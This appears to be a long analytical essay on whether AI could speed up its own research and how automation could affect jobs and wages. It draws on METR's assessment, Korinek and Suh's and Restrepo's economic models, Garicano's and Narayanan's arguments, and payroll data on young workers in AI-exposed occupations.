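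The 9% estimate averages over a period in which AI's contribution was rising, and it predates METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per index point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's findings make that somewhat more likely. METR saw neither strong diminishing returns nor a clear bottleneck, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it didn't publish an estimate of the gain per index point, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has passed 15%.

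Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's results would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That assumes the acceleration will continue, which is disputed. If Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the past year because AI became a good assistant, it might need AI to become a good independent researcher to double its pace again. The polls and benchmarks can't measure how hard that will be.

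### Which data would settle the question

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be progress that kept speeding up over several generations of models, even after researchers subtracted the effect of extra chips and staff. To subtract that effect, they need to know how fast a company's algorithms are improving and how fast its research effort is growing. If both rates are steady, dividing the first by the second gives r, the measure of returns to research.

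Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate the growth of a company's research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of the budget. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold. Its research effort then grows about threefold a year.

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year at the first stage of training, and estimates of 3.5 and 10 times for the whole process of building a model. Given the research effort in the example, these figures imply r values of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1. If r were twice the value behind the 15% requirement, and nothing else in the calculation changed, a gain of 7.5% a point would be enough, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. The finding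 that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on the estimate of r.

Outsiders lack some basic figures. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that do research. Headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees, and estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to report what share of their technical advances comes from AI. That share would be more useful than the share of tasks Claude leads, because a company might give AI thousands of small tasks and still get most of its progress from a few human ideas.

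Anthropic already has much of this information. The data METR examined included the historical efficiency of the company's algorithms, its headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. McCandlish's argument against publishing what drives the speed-up is weaker for annual growth rates and budget shares than for research methods, which competitors could copy. Those rates and shares would let outsiders estimate r without learning how Anthropic made any particular improvement.

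## How machines could replace most workers without an intelligence explosion

An employer who is thinking of replacing a claims handler with a machine doesn't need to know whether AI research is speeding up. She needs to know whether the machine handles claims well enough and whether it costs less. The argument that machines could replace most workers without an intelligence explosion starts from there and has five premises:

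1. An employer can replace a worker with any machine that does the work adequately at a lower cost.
2. A machine can meet that standard without being able to improve itself.
3. After machines stop becoming more capable, they can still get cheaper and spread to more employers.
4. Machines come to meet the standard in most of the work that people now do for pay.
5. The economy doesn't create enough new work for people to make up for the loss.

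The first three are easy to defend. "Adequately" means well enough for the employer, which can be a low standard. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, describes automated customer service as "universally reviled", yet many companies are trying to shrink or close their call centres.

Machines that can't improve themselves have transformed employment before. As tractors spread, agriculture fell from 40% of US employment at the start of the twentieth century to less than 2% today, according to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024). Most people who would once have farmed found other work, so this history doesn't support the fifth premise. Deming and colleagues also found that the US job market was more stable from 1990 to 2017, when the internet spread, than in any other period in nearly 150 years.

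Forecasters disagree about the last two premises. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tawil attributes the disagreement to uncertainties including how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it can substitute for people and what it costs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he doubts that new jobs will fully make up for the losses.

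### Twenty years with no better AI

If no company trained a more capable AI model for the next twenty years, there could be no intelligence explosion in that time. Chips could still get cheaper, engineers could keep building products around the existing models, and employers could keep adopting them.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a view of AI progress in which new technology passes through four stages. People invent a method, turn it into products, start using the products, and eventually change their organisations, laws and habits to suit them. The freeze stops only the first stage.

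Falling computing costs alone would make some work worth automating. In the earlier example, AI could settle an insurance claim, but the computing cost £90 and a clerk's time cost £30. If the cost of computing fell by a quarter each year, the AI would be cheaper than the clerk after four years, even if its abilities had not improved.

Current systems make a lot of mistakes, but they can still save labour. MIT Sloan describes research in which AI's success rate ranged from below 50% on text-based legal tasks to above 70% on text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking the machine's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the machine succeeds 70% of the time and a person redoes the failures, the average task takes 33 minutes of human time, a saving of 45%. At a 50% success rate, the saving is 25%.

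Companies would find it hard to match those success rates at first. The researchers gave the AI all the information it needed for each task, whereas a company's information may be incomplete or scattered across systems. Mertens, one of the researchers, warns against reading the rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should take over now. But twenty years would give companies plenty of time to organise their records.

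Estimates of how much work a freeze would leave for people vary widely. De Valence's *Recent Research on AI Effects on Employment and Work* reports an estimate that 2.5% of US jobs would be at risk if existing uses of AI spread across the economy. That is probably too low for the thought experiment, since companies would also find new uses for the same models.

At the other extreme, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, which sells AI, told an interviewer that the number of white-collar workers would almost certainly fall within five years even if AI progress stalled (Fortune, 2025). He thinks existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if companies had enough of the right data. But training models on new data would make them more capable, so he is assuming only that algorithms stop improving, while capability could still grow.

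Twenty years might also be too short. Automatic telephone exchanges could do a switchboard operator's job, but according to Semafor, operators took at least six decades to disappear after the exchanges were invented, and the United States still had 340,000 operators in the 1950s. AI could spread faster because most offices already have the computers they need to use it.

The thought experiment shows that displacement could continue for many years after AI stopped improving. It doesn't show that today's AI could replace most workers, and the error rates suggest that it couldn't. But if AI became as reliable as a competent office worker before it stopped improving, twenty years of adoption could eliminate most office jobs.

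### Lost tasks, cheaper production and new tasks

The standard economic model of automation is the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use in *Automation and New Tasks* to explain changes in US employment. In this model, production consists of tasks, and employers assign each one to people or machines. Automation reduces the demand for workers by displacing them from tasks they used to do, but it also raises demand by lowering costs, so the economy produces more and needs more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks always raise the demand for workers.

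For example, suppose people do 60% of the work in an economy, measured by value, and machines do the rest. Machines then take over a tenth of the human work, and output rises by the amount they save.

| | Workers' share of output | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Machines cost 10% less than workers | 54% | 100.6 | 54.3 |
| Machines cost 90% less than workers | 54% | 105.4 | 56.9 |
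| Machines cost 90% less, and new tasks raise workers' share by five points | 59% | 105.4 | 62.2 |

The second row shows what economists call so-so automation. The machines are just cheap enough for employers to install, so workers lose a tenth of their tasks, but the saving is too small to create much demand for other work. Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI that took over the same tasks. The calculation leaves out any extra investment the savings lead to, which could increase output and pay further.

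An economy can lose jobs this way without any dramatic advance in technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a later review of the model, also covers technology that makes people more productive at tasks they already do. An AI system that helps a lawyer draft contracts faster is one example, as long as the lawyer still does the drafting.

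### When 100 employees become 40

The same effects can occur within one company. If 100 employees do all the work and AI takes over 60% of it, the company needs only 40 people to produce as much as before. To employ 100 again, it would have to produce 2.5 times as much.

Whether it can sell that much depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas identifies this response, called the elasticity of demand, as one of two things that determine whether automation leads to layoffs. The table assumes that the AI is free and prices fall in line with costs.

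| Extra sales for each 1% fall in price | Employees if wages were the only cost | Employees if wages were half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63 | 48 |
| 1% | 100 | 57 |
| 2% | 250 | 82 |

If wages were the only cost, AI would cut the price by 60%, and a demand elasticity of 1 would be enough to bring back every job. If wages were half the cost, the price would fall by only 30%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.6. Demand for a software company's work might be that elastic if its customers had many projects they couldn't previously afford. Demand for tax return processing probably wouldn't be, since people don't file more returns when filing gets cheaper.

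Imas's other factor is the number of different tasks in a job. If AI takes over 60% of every employee's tasks, employees can spend more time on the rest, and the company may keep more of them if demand grows. But if 60 of the 100 employees do only the automated task, they have no other tasks to move to. For this reason, Imas worries more about trucking and warehousing than most people do. The way a company arranges its work also matters. If each employee ran a small branch alone, the company couldn't lay off 60 of them without closing branches.

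### Lost jobs and lost pay

Machines can replace workers without leaving them unemployed. If an interpreter earns £30 an hour and an AI system does equally good work for £12, she might keep her job by accepting £12. But if the legal minimum wage is £13, nobody can legally hire her for £12, so she loses the job even though the technology is the same.

Most economic models of full automation assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. Unemployment therefore never rises in these models, and any harm to workers takes the form of lower pay. In a real economy, some workers would become unemployed instead, because of minimum wages, welfare payments and people's unwillingness to work for very little.

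### How wages could collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do all the tasks below a certain level of difficulty. In the main model, that level rises exponentially at a fixed rate, like the steady improvement of computer chips, and AI doesn't speed it up. Wages in this model can collapse even without recursive self-improvement.

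Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If the economy has plenty of machines for the tasks they can do, people do only the tasks that machines can't. Output depends on having enough people for those tasks, so they earn high wages. But if automation gets ahead of investment, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, and people have to do some of them. Those people can't earn more than it would cost to use a machine for the same work.

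The results below use Korinek and Suh's starting values and assume that the stock of machines and equipment stays fixed. Output and wages both start at 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Wages are lowest when machines can do about 82% of the tasks. The economy still can't run without people doing the other 18%, but too many people are competing for those tasks for the pay to be good.

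Investment can keep wages from collapsing if automation is slow enough. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines learn about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year. If machines learn every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before full automation, however much people save and invest. If machines learn every task within five years, wages collapse after about three years.

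In a fourth scenario, machines quickly learn a large share of the tasks, but the rest are much harder to learn. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up and human labour is scarce again.

In an extension of the model that comes closer to the frozen-capability case, machines suddenly become able to do a batch of new tasks, but companies haven't yet built the computing power this requires. Wages fall as companies build it, then rise once everyone has moved out of the automated tasks, because further investment makes people more valuable in the remaining work. So if AI capability froze, pay might fall for years and then recover, as long as there was still enough work that machines couldn't do.

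Other extensions make the outcome for workers worse or better. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation for this purpose reduces output only a little at first, but eventually sacrifices almost all of what the economy could have produced.

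In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines also automate research, faster technological progress can raise wages again after a collapse. Workers could therefore be worse off if machines took over most tasks without speeding up research than if they did both.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking people would always have some work worth doing. Suppose an AI system can review 10 contracts or translate 20 letters in an hour, while a person can review one contract or translate four letters. The AI is faster at both jobs, but the person is less far behind at translation. Every hour she spends translating frees 12 minutes of the AI's time, enough to review two more contracts.

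She can therefore earn up to the price of 12 minutes of machine time, which is £20 if the machine costs £100 an hour and £2 if it costs £10. As long as machine time is scarce, comparative advantage guarantees that her work has some value, but not that she can live on what she earns.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this implies for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which it doesn't.

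Restrepo shows that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If some kinds were left entirely to people, as comparative advantage might seem to imply, they would hold back everything else as computing power grew, because the number of people is fixed. People who do the same work as machines earn only the value of the computing power they save.

People may do some supplementary work without any competition from machines. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo predicts most human work won't be automated, but he claims only that much of it may not be. In his model, employers don't automate such work because people do it so cheaply that replacing them would waste computing power. The work wouldn't lead to high pay, because employers would automate it if wages rose above the cost of that computing power.

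Even so, Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they wouldn't earn less outside the zone, because if they did, moving them into it would increase output. But workers' share of output would still shrink. If total wages rose from 60 to 70 while output grew from 100 to 10,000, their share would fall from 60% to 0.7%.

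Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy where people have no computing power or other equipment. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already have plenty of equipment and earn more because of it. In their model, the wage after full automation equals what people could produce with no equipment, which is also the lowest wage possible under Restrepo's argument. Wages could therefore fall by nearly two-thirds from today's level without going below that minimum.

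The guarantee is also weaker if the zone needs scarce land or energy, because AI companies could outbid the people in it. Restrepo replies that landowners would gain, and that people own land as well as their labour, but this doesn't help a worker who rents her home.

Some workers' pay can also fall while total wages rise. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay falls to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If the supply of computing power limits automation, total wages rise smoothly and workers have time to change tasks. If machines could do the work as soon as someone found the right algorithm, pay might drop suddenly. A freeze would look more like the first case, since the AI would already exist and companies would still be building the capacity to use it.

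### Could AI that does most jobs also do AI research?

The best objection to this argument is that its fourth premise makes an explosion likely. AI research is a job, so an AI system that can do most jobs could probably do it too. The company that built the system would have a strong reason to use it to build a better one. The thought experiment avoids this problem only by assuming that AI stops improving.

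The economic models don't resolve the objection either. Korinek and Suh's main model fixes the speed of automation in advance. In Restrepo's model, AI can do scientific research without necessarily causing an explosion, but he assumes that AI software eventually stops becoming more efficient. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that most economists who study AI leave out recursive self-improvement.

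A better reply is that each outcome has different requirements:

| | Replacing most workers | An intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Most paid tasks, about as well as ordinary workers | AI research, including the parts that are hardest to automate |
| What it must cost | Less than the workers, including installation and checking | Little enough to run a very large research workforce |
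| Who must adopt it | Employers throughout the economy | One or a few AI companies |
| What else must be true | New work for people doesn't make up for the losses | Returns to research stay high as ideas get harder to find and chips stay scarce |

A machine could match typical accountants, receptionists and insurance clerks but still be a poor AI researcher. Tadepalli uses the example of first-year students to argue that millions of mediocre researchers might not make up for a lack of good ones.

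Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research and development, because researchers need many skills besides abstract reasoning. Epoch AI judged that six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do require only reasoning with words, logic or mathematics. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

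That is good evidence about medicine but weak evidence about AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. So far, events fit Chan and colleagues' view that machines will take over AI research early. AI has probably been the main cause of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, and it has not yet displaced workers on a comparable scale across the economy. But people still direct that research, so Epoch AI could be right that it will be fully automated late.

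Epoch AI also argues that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work. It estimates that research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in US output per hour of work since 1988, and that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI companies could therefore earn far more by selling systems that do office work than systems that do research. This gives them a reason to replace workers even if self-improvement is disappointing.

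But it doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely. An AI company doesn't have to sell its research to benefit from it, and the US economy as a whole is weak evidence of how much one company could gain by improving its own models.

The reply is strongest if AI can do AI research but r, the measure of returns to research, is below 1. Self-improvement would then fade after a burst of progress, but by then the same systems might be good enough to do most other jobs. Employers could spend the next twenty years adopting them, as in the frozen-capability case.

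The objection still has some force. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of AI research, and only low returns from that research, a shortage of chips or a decision to stop could prevent an explosion. If an explosion were possible, it would also probably begin long before most people had lost their jobs, because an AI company can put a new system to work on research within weeks, while employers may take decades to replace their staff.

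Mass automation could also weaken one of the main limits on self-improvement. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to stop an explosion driven by software alone, but accepts that AI could speed up chip production if companies used it throughout the supply chain. Machines that had replaced most workers could help build chip factories, power stations and data centres. Automating most work without an explosion might therefore make one more likely later.

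## How AI could advance rapidly while most people keep their jobs

In the summer of 2026, an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematics problem that had been open for 87 years. That July, Noah Smith pointed out on his economics blog, Noahpinion, that long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had a decade earlier. Smith believes that humans have now built machines smarter than themselves and that this has hardly affected employment so far.

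In an intelligence explosion, AI might get far better within months while most jobs changed slowly. Skill at AI research might not carry over to other work, and one slow step can hold up a whole process. Employers also need time to reorganise, check AI's work and settle who is liable for mistakes. These obstacles could be temporary, but if an explosion took six months and employers took twenty years to adopt the results, most people could still be working long after AI had surpassed them.

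### One ability or many

Whether an AI's research skill carries over to other jobs depends on how many separate abilities intelligence contains. The economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2026 that this was one of his main disagreements with Yudkowsky when they first debated the dangers of AI. If intelligence is mostly a few general ways of learning, an AI that became superhuman at mathematics and programming could soon learn almost any other job. But if it is mostly a huge collection of specialized skills, developers would have to work on each kind of job separately.

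Hanson imagines a country that teaches its students only mathematics. It could do quite well by giving its most important jobs to the best students, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard tasks easily too. But the country couldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice to the rest of the world, which needs very little of it.

A mathematics exam selects students who were already quick learners, whereas training an AI on millions of mathematical problems may make it good at mathematics and not much else. An AI that matches a brilliant mathematician's results may therefore lack the mathematician's other abilities.

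Hanson bets that clever people mostly have brains that are better at absorbing many inherited methods, rather than a few general tricks. He concludes that even an explosion in mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy. But this doesn't follow from his bet alone. If a better brain helps a person learn every kind of task, better learning algorithms might do the same for a machine, and automated AI researchers would be looking for those algorithms.

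Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that no system, however advanced its algorithms, can get good at solving problems without access to those problems, and that only slow, expensive use in the real world provides them. An AI can attempt thousands of programming exercises overnight, but it can't learn that quickly whether its advice on a two-year merger was good. Reed's argument is strong for work with such slow feedback, but weaker for work like settling insurance claims, where companies already have records of many past cases.

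Hanson also notes that the total pay of programmers hasn't noticeably risen, even though programming is where AI seems to help most. He thinks it should have risen if AI had made programmers much more productive. This is weak evidence, because total pay would rise only if customers bought a lot more software as it got cheaper. One of Hanson's readers adds that many software engineers recognised the value of AI agents only about a year ago, and that companies haven't yet been through an annual round of pay reviews and hiring plans since they began to adapt.

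In some work, even an AI with every relevant skill might not do much better than people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes in his July post, think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast events such as elections, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Even if they're right, an AI that only matched human forecasters could still replace them if it cost less.

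### One slow step

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients: four to find the compound and eight for clinical trials and approval. If AI found compounds instantly, each drug would still take eight years. Some chemists might lose their jobs, but the doctors and nurses who run trials would be as busy as before, or busier if AI proposed more compounds than chemists used to.

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses drug development to explain why he expects AI to have a large economic effect but produce much less growth than many people in Silicon Valley predict. In an interview with Persuasion, he called trials and approvals "weak links" that AI wouldn't suddenly speed up. He pointed out in a conversation published by Epoch AI that doctors also have to learn to use a new medicine. Computing is an earlier example of how much such links can matter. The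 economist Charles Jones writes in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the computer on a desk today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but the person using it isn't 100 million times as productive.

Jobs can have weak links too. Garicano says a radiologist spends only 30% of the working day looking at scans. If AI read every scan perfectly, a hospital could do its present work with seven radiologists instead of ten. Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record rates, according to the Bendheim Center for Finance's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of Garicano's talk about his latest book.

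In that talk, Garicano argued that AI helps people with a task until it reaches an "autonomy threshold", where it can do the task alone, and then replaces them. In driving, for example, cruise control is below the threshold and a self-driving car is above it. The threshold is higher for messy jobs, which combine several tasks or depend on relationships. He expects only a few per cent of jobs to consist of clean, easily checked tasks. He thinks most careers will survive because they combine mental work with social or physical work.

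These shares are guesses, and Garicano admits that economists lack good research on which bundles will last. He thinks the main threat to workers is that employers will break up the bundles. A hospital might let AI read the scans, have nurses talk to patients, and share one senior radiologist with nine other hospitals for the hard cases. More people could then do what remained of the ordinary radiologist's job, so its pay would fall.

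There is some evidence that workers can move to the tasks AI leaves them. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that from 2010 to 2023 employers wanted fewer people in occupations whose tasks AI could do. The fall was smaller when AI could do only a few of the tasks, because workers put more effort into the others. Companies that adopted AI also became more productive and wanted more staff, so the overall effect on employment was modest. Most of this period came before generative AI, and newer systems may leave workers with fewer tasks to move to.

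### Reorganising, checking and accepting blame

Adopting a machine can require rebuilding the organisation around it. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of factories adopting electricity. A steam engine used to drive the whole factory through gears and belts, and owners first replaced it with electric power. The gains came only when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it and so arrange the machines along an assembly line. Developing this approach took 40 years and also changed how companies trained, hired and fired workers.

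Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "AI as Normal Technology", though they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution. They think the last stage of adoption, when organisations and institutions adapt, will take decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering. Narayanan concludes that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan's argument is much stronger against sudden unemployment than against eventual unemployment. Companies that spend twenty years reorganising could still end up with far fewer employees, and he himself expects future jobs to be radically different. He also accepts that something like recursive self-improvement could break the historical pattern, though he says he isn't very worried about it.

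Checking AI's work also takes time. A software engineer who replied to Hanson's post said that if he used AI to rewrite part of his company's code to run three times as fast, his colleagues might well reject the new code, because they would have to understand it and trust the AI that wrote it. Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and one to review. If AI did all the writing, the same staff could finish up to five times as many changes. But if the AI's unfamiliar code took three hours to review, they could finish only about 1.7 times as many.

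Companies also need someone to take responsibility. Garicano asks who would pay if an AI agent broke a contract or harmed a third party. He thinks people will want a fair procedure when they can't judge the result, and that they will share private information only with someone they trust. Laws that require a human would make it even harder to replace workers.

An experiment with German managers gives some support to this account. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, November 2026) reports the answers of managers at 1,435 firms who imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers, chosen at random, considered standardised entry-level tasks, while the others considered entry-level tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. They also thought human oversight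 was more important, but only by 0.15 points.

The experiment measured what managers said they would do, which may differ from what they do when AI is much cheaper than a recruit. Before reading about the tasks, the same managers had said they expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase demand for experienced workers to work alongside it, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

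### What the employment data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updated in August) provides the best-known evidence on US jobs. It uses payroll records from ADP for a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees, and ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

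Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations didn't become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, so a count of redundancies wouldn't show the change. Base pay in ADP's data hardly changed either, but that measure leaves out bonuses and shares.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rose where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, but other causes could explain at least part of the gap. The next table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms in ADP's records since 2018. The gap is the difference in employment growth since November 2022.

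| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap and controlling for working from home changes it only a little, but controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education could also remove part of AI's real effect, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

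The economist David Deming suspects that remote work is behind the fall in junior hiring, which he told OPB seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT came out (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, points out that the first version of ChatGPT was nowhere near good enough to replace people.

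Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. But they found that young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Deming's point about timing is therefore a stronger argument against AI having started the trends than against AI having caused the recent widening.

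Other studies make a large effect on young workers look less certain. Rost and Stephany summarise several of them:

| Study | Where | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlie and Wu | United States | No significant relative rise in unemployment among recent college graduates |
| Lambert and Schindler | Several settings | The link between AI and junior hiring weakens after allowing for working from home |
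| Arntz and colleagues | Germany | Lower employment among exposed workers aged 20 to 29, but not statistically significant; recession seen as the main cause |
| Ando and colleagues | 110 economies | Fewer job adverts in exposed occupations, but no significantly larger fall for junior posts |

Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the ADP data. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may become a shop manager, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. She may still earn less than she would have as a programmer. EPI's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has also risen among young workers who didn't go to college, which is harder to attribute to AI because they are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

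The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the employment gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of this difference to education, health care and public administration. They don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

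Payroll records from a fixed group of firms may also miss jobs at new firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), which examines why job losses appear before job creation, compares firms that existed in 1978 with those that entered 84 US industries over the next twenty years. As a group, the entrants kept about 80% of their initial employment, so many of the jobs they created lasted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own results are similar when they let firms enter and leave their sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

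Overall, the data suggest that AI may be closing some entry-level jobs while most people keep theirs, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if employers used AI much more. According to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they were using AI. By February 2026, the figure was still below one in five, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*. Part of that rise may reflect a change in the wording of the Census Bureau's question in November 2025. Individual workers have adopted AI faster than firms, with estimates approaching 50%, but employees can use a chatbot to draft emails without their company reorganising.

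So far, AI adoption doesn't seem to have reduced total employment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* describes research by Bick and colleagues that found no reduction in the United States or Europe. Early results can understate later gains, because companies have to pay for data systems, training and new procedures before they benefit.

### Could better AI remove the obstacles?

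The examples from history have an important weakness, which is that AI, unlike the electric motors installed in factories, might be able to redesign the companies that adopt it. If an intelligence explosion produced systems far more capable than people, those systems could work on the obstacles slowing their own adoption.

Automated engineers could start by broadening their own narrow skills. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes in a November post on Noahpinion, expects them to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as AI companies have now. These environments are simulated tasks that AI can practise repeatedly. If they were realistic enough, they could teach AI accounting or customer service as well as programming. Reed's objection still applies to jobs that nobody can simulate well.

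Robotics would let AI do physical work. Smith thinks the type of AI behind today's chatbots will probably be able to handle robotics, but Hanson says attempts to train AI on simulated physics have produced only limited gains so far. Manufacturers would also have to build the robots, which takes much longer than copying software.

Homebuilding is an example of work where good robots might achieve little by themselves. In his conversation with Garicano, the Persuasion host Yascha Mounk recalled Sam Altman predicting in about 2018 that robots would be building homes in Silicon Valley within three to five years. That didn't happen, though one failed forecast doesn't show that future robots won't be able to do it. Mounk thinks the main constraints on building are planning rules and local opposition, and even excellent robots wouldn't remove those.

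Checking could speed up sooner. In the earlier example, AI tools that cut the review of each change from three hours to half an hour would let the staff finish ten times as many changes as before they had AI. But reviewers would need good reasons to trust those tools, especially if the tools made the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. An AI company could deal with liability by agreeing to pay for certain errors, but it or its insurer would need to know how common those errors were. Finding that out could take years for rare and expensive errors.

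New firms could avoid much of this delay because they have no old organisation to change. Garicano expects some experts to run companies alone with the help of many AIs. One reader who replied to Hanson thinks start-ups can adapt fast enough to threaten established companies. If a new insurer settled claims with a tenth of the staff and charged less, older insurers would lose customers, and their employees could lose their jobs even if those insurers never adopted AI.

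This may be the strongest reply to the view that adoption must take decades, because it doesn't depend on persuading reluctant managers. It applies best to businesses such as software, where a start-up needs little equipment and customers can switch easily. It applies less to insurers, which need capital and a licence, and to drug companies, which have to wait for trials.

### Steady progress and sudden adoption

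In his November post, Smith argues that people pay too much attention to whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In three years, AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within relatively few years, even at the present pace of progress.

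Smith also doubts that smooth progress would have smooth effects. Employers have little reason to adopt a technology until it is useful enough to justify its cost, and then its contribution to productivity can grow very quickly before levelling off. He says each invention creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities", and cites research that found this pattern in the spread of electricity and computer-controlled machines.

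That is compatible with Narayanan's account of electricity, because each factory could gain quickly once its owner had rebuilt it, even though the change took decades to reach all factories. Similarly, AI could change many workplaces suddenly while national employment changes gradually, if companies or occupations adopt it at different times. These changes might happen closer together than they did with electricity, because a developer can offer a new model to every accountancy firm in the country on the same day.

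The table shows how an explosion and the speed of adoption could interact. Suppose the economy has 100 occupations of equal size, and AI becomes good and cheap enough to do the work of five more every year. An explosion would fit ten years of this progress into the first year, and then the old pace would resume. Once AI can do an occupation's work, employers switch to it at a steady rate over either two years or twenty.

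| | Work automated after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, two-year adoption | 20% | 45% |
| Steady progress, twenty-year adoption | 3% | 13% |
| Explosion, two-year adoption | 65% | 90% |
| Explosion, twenty-year adoption | 13% | 34% |

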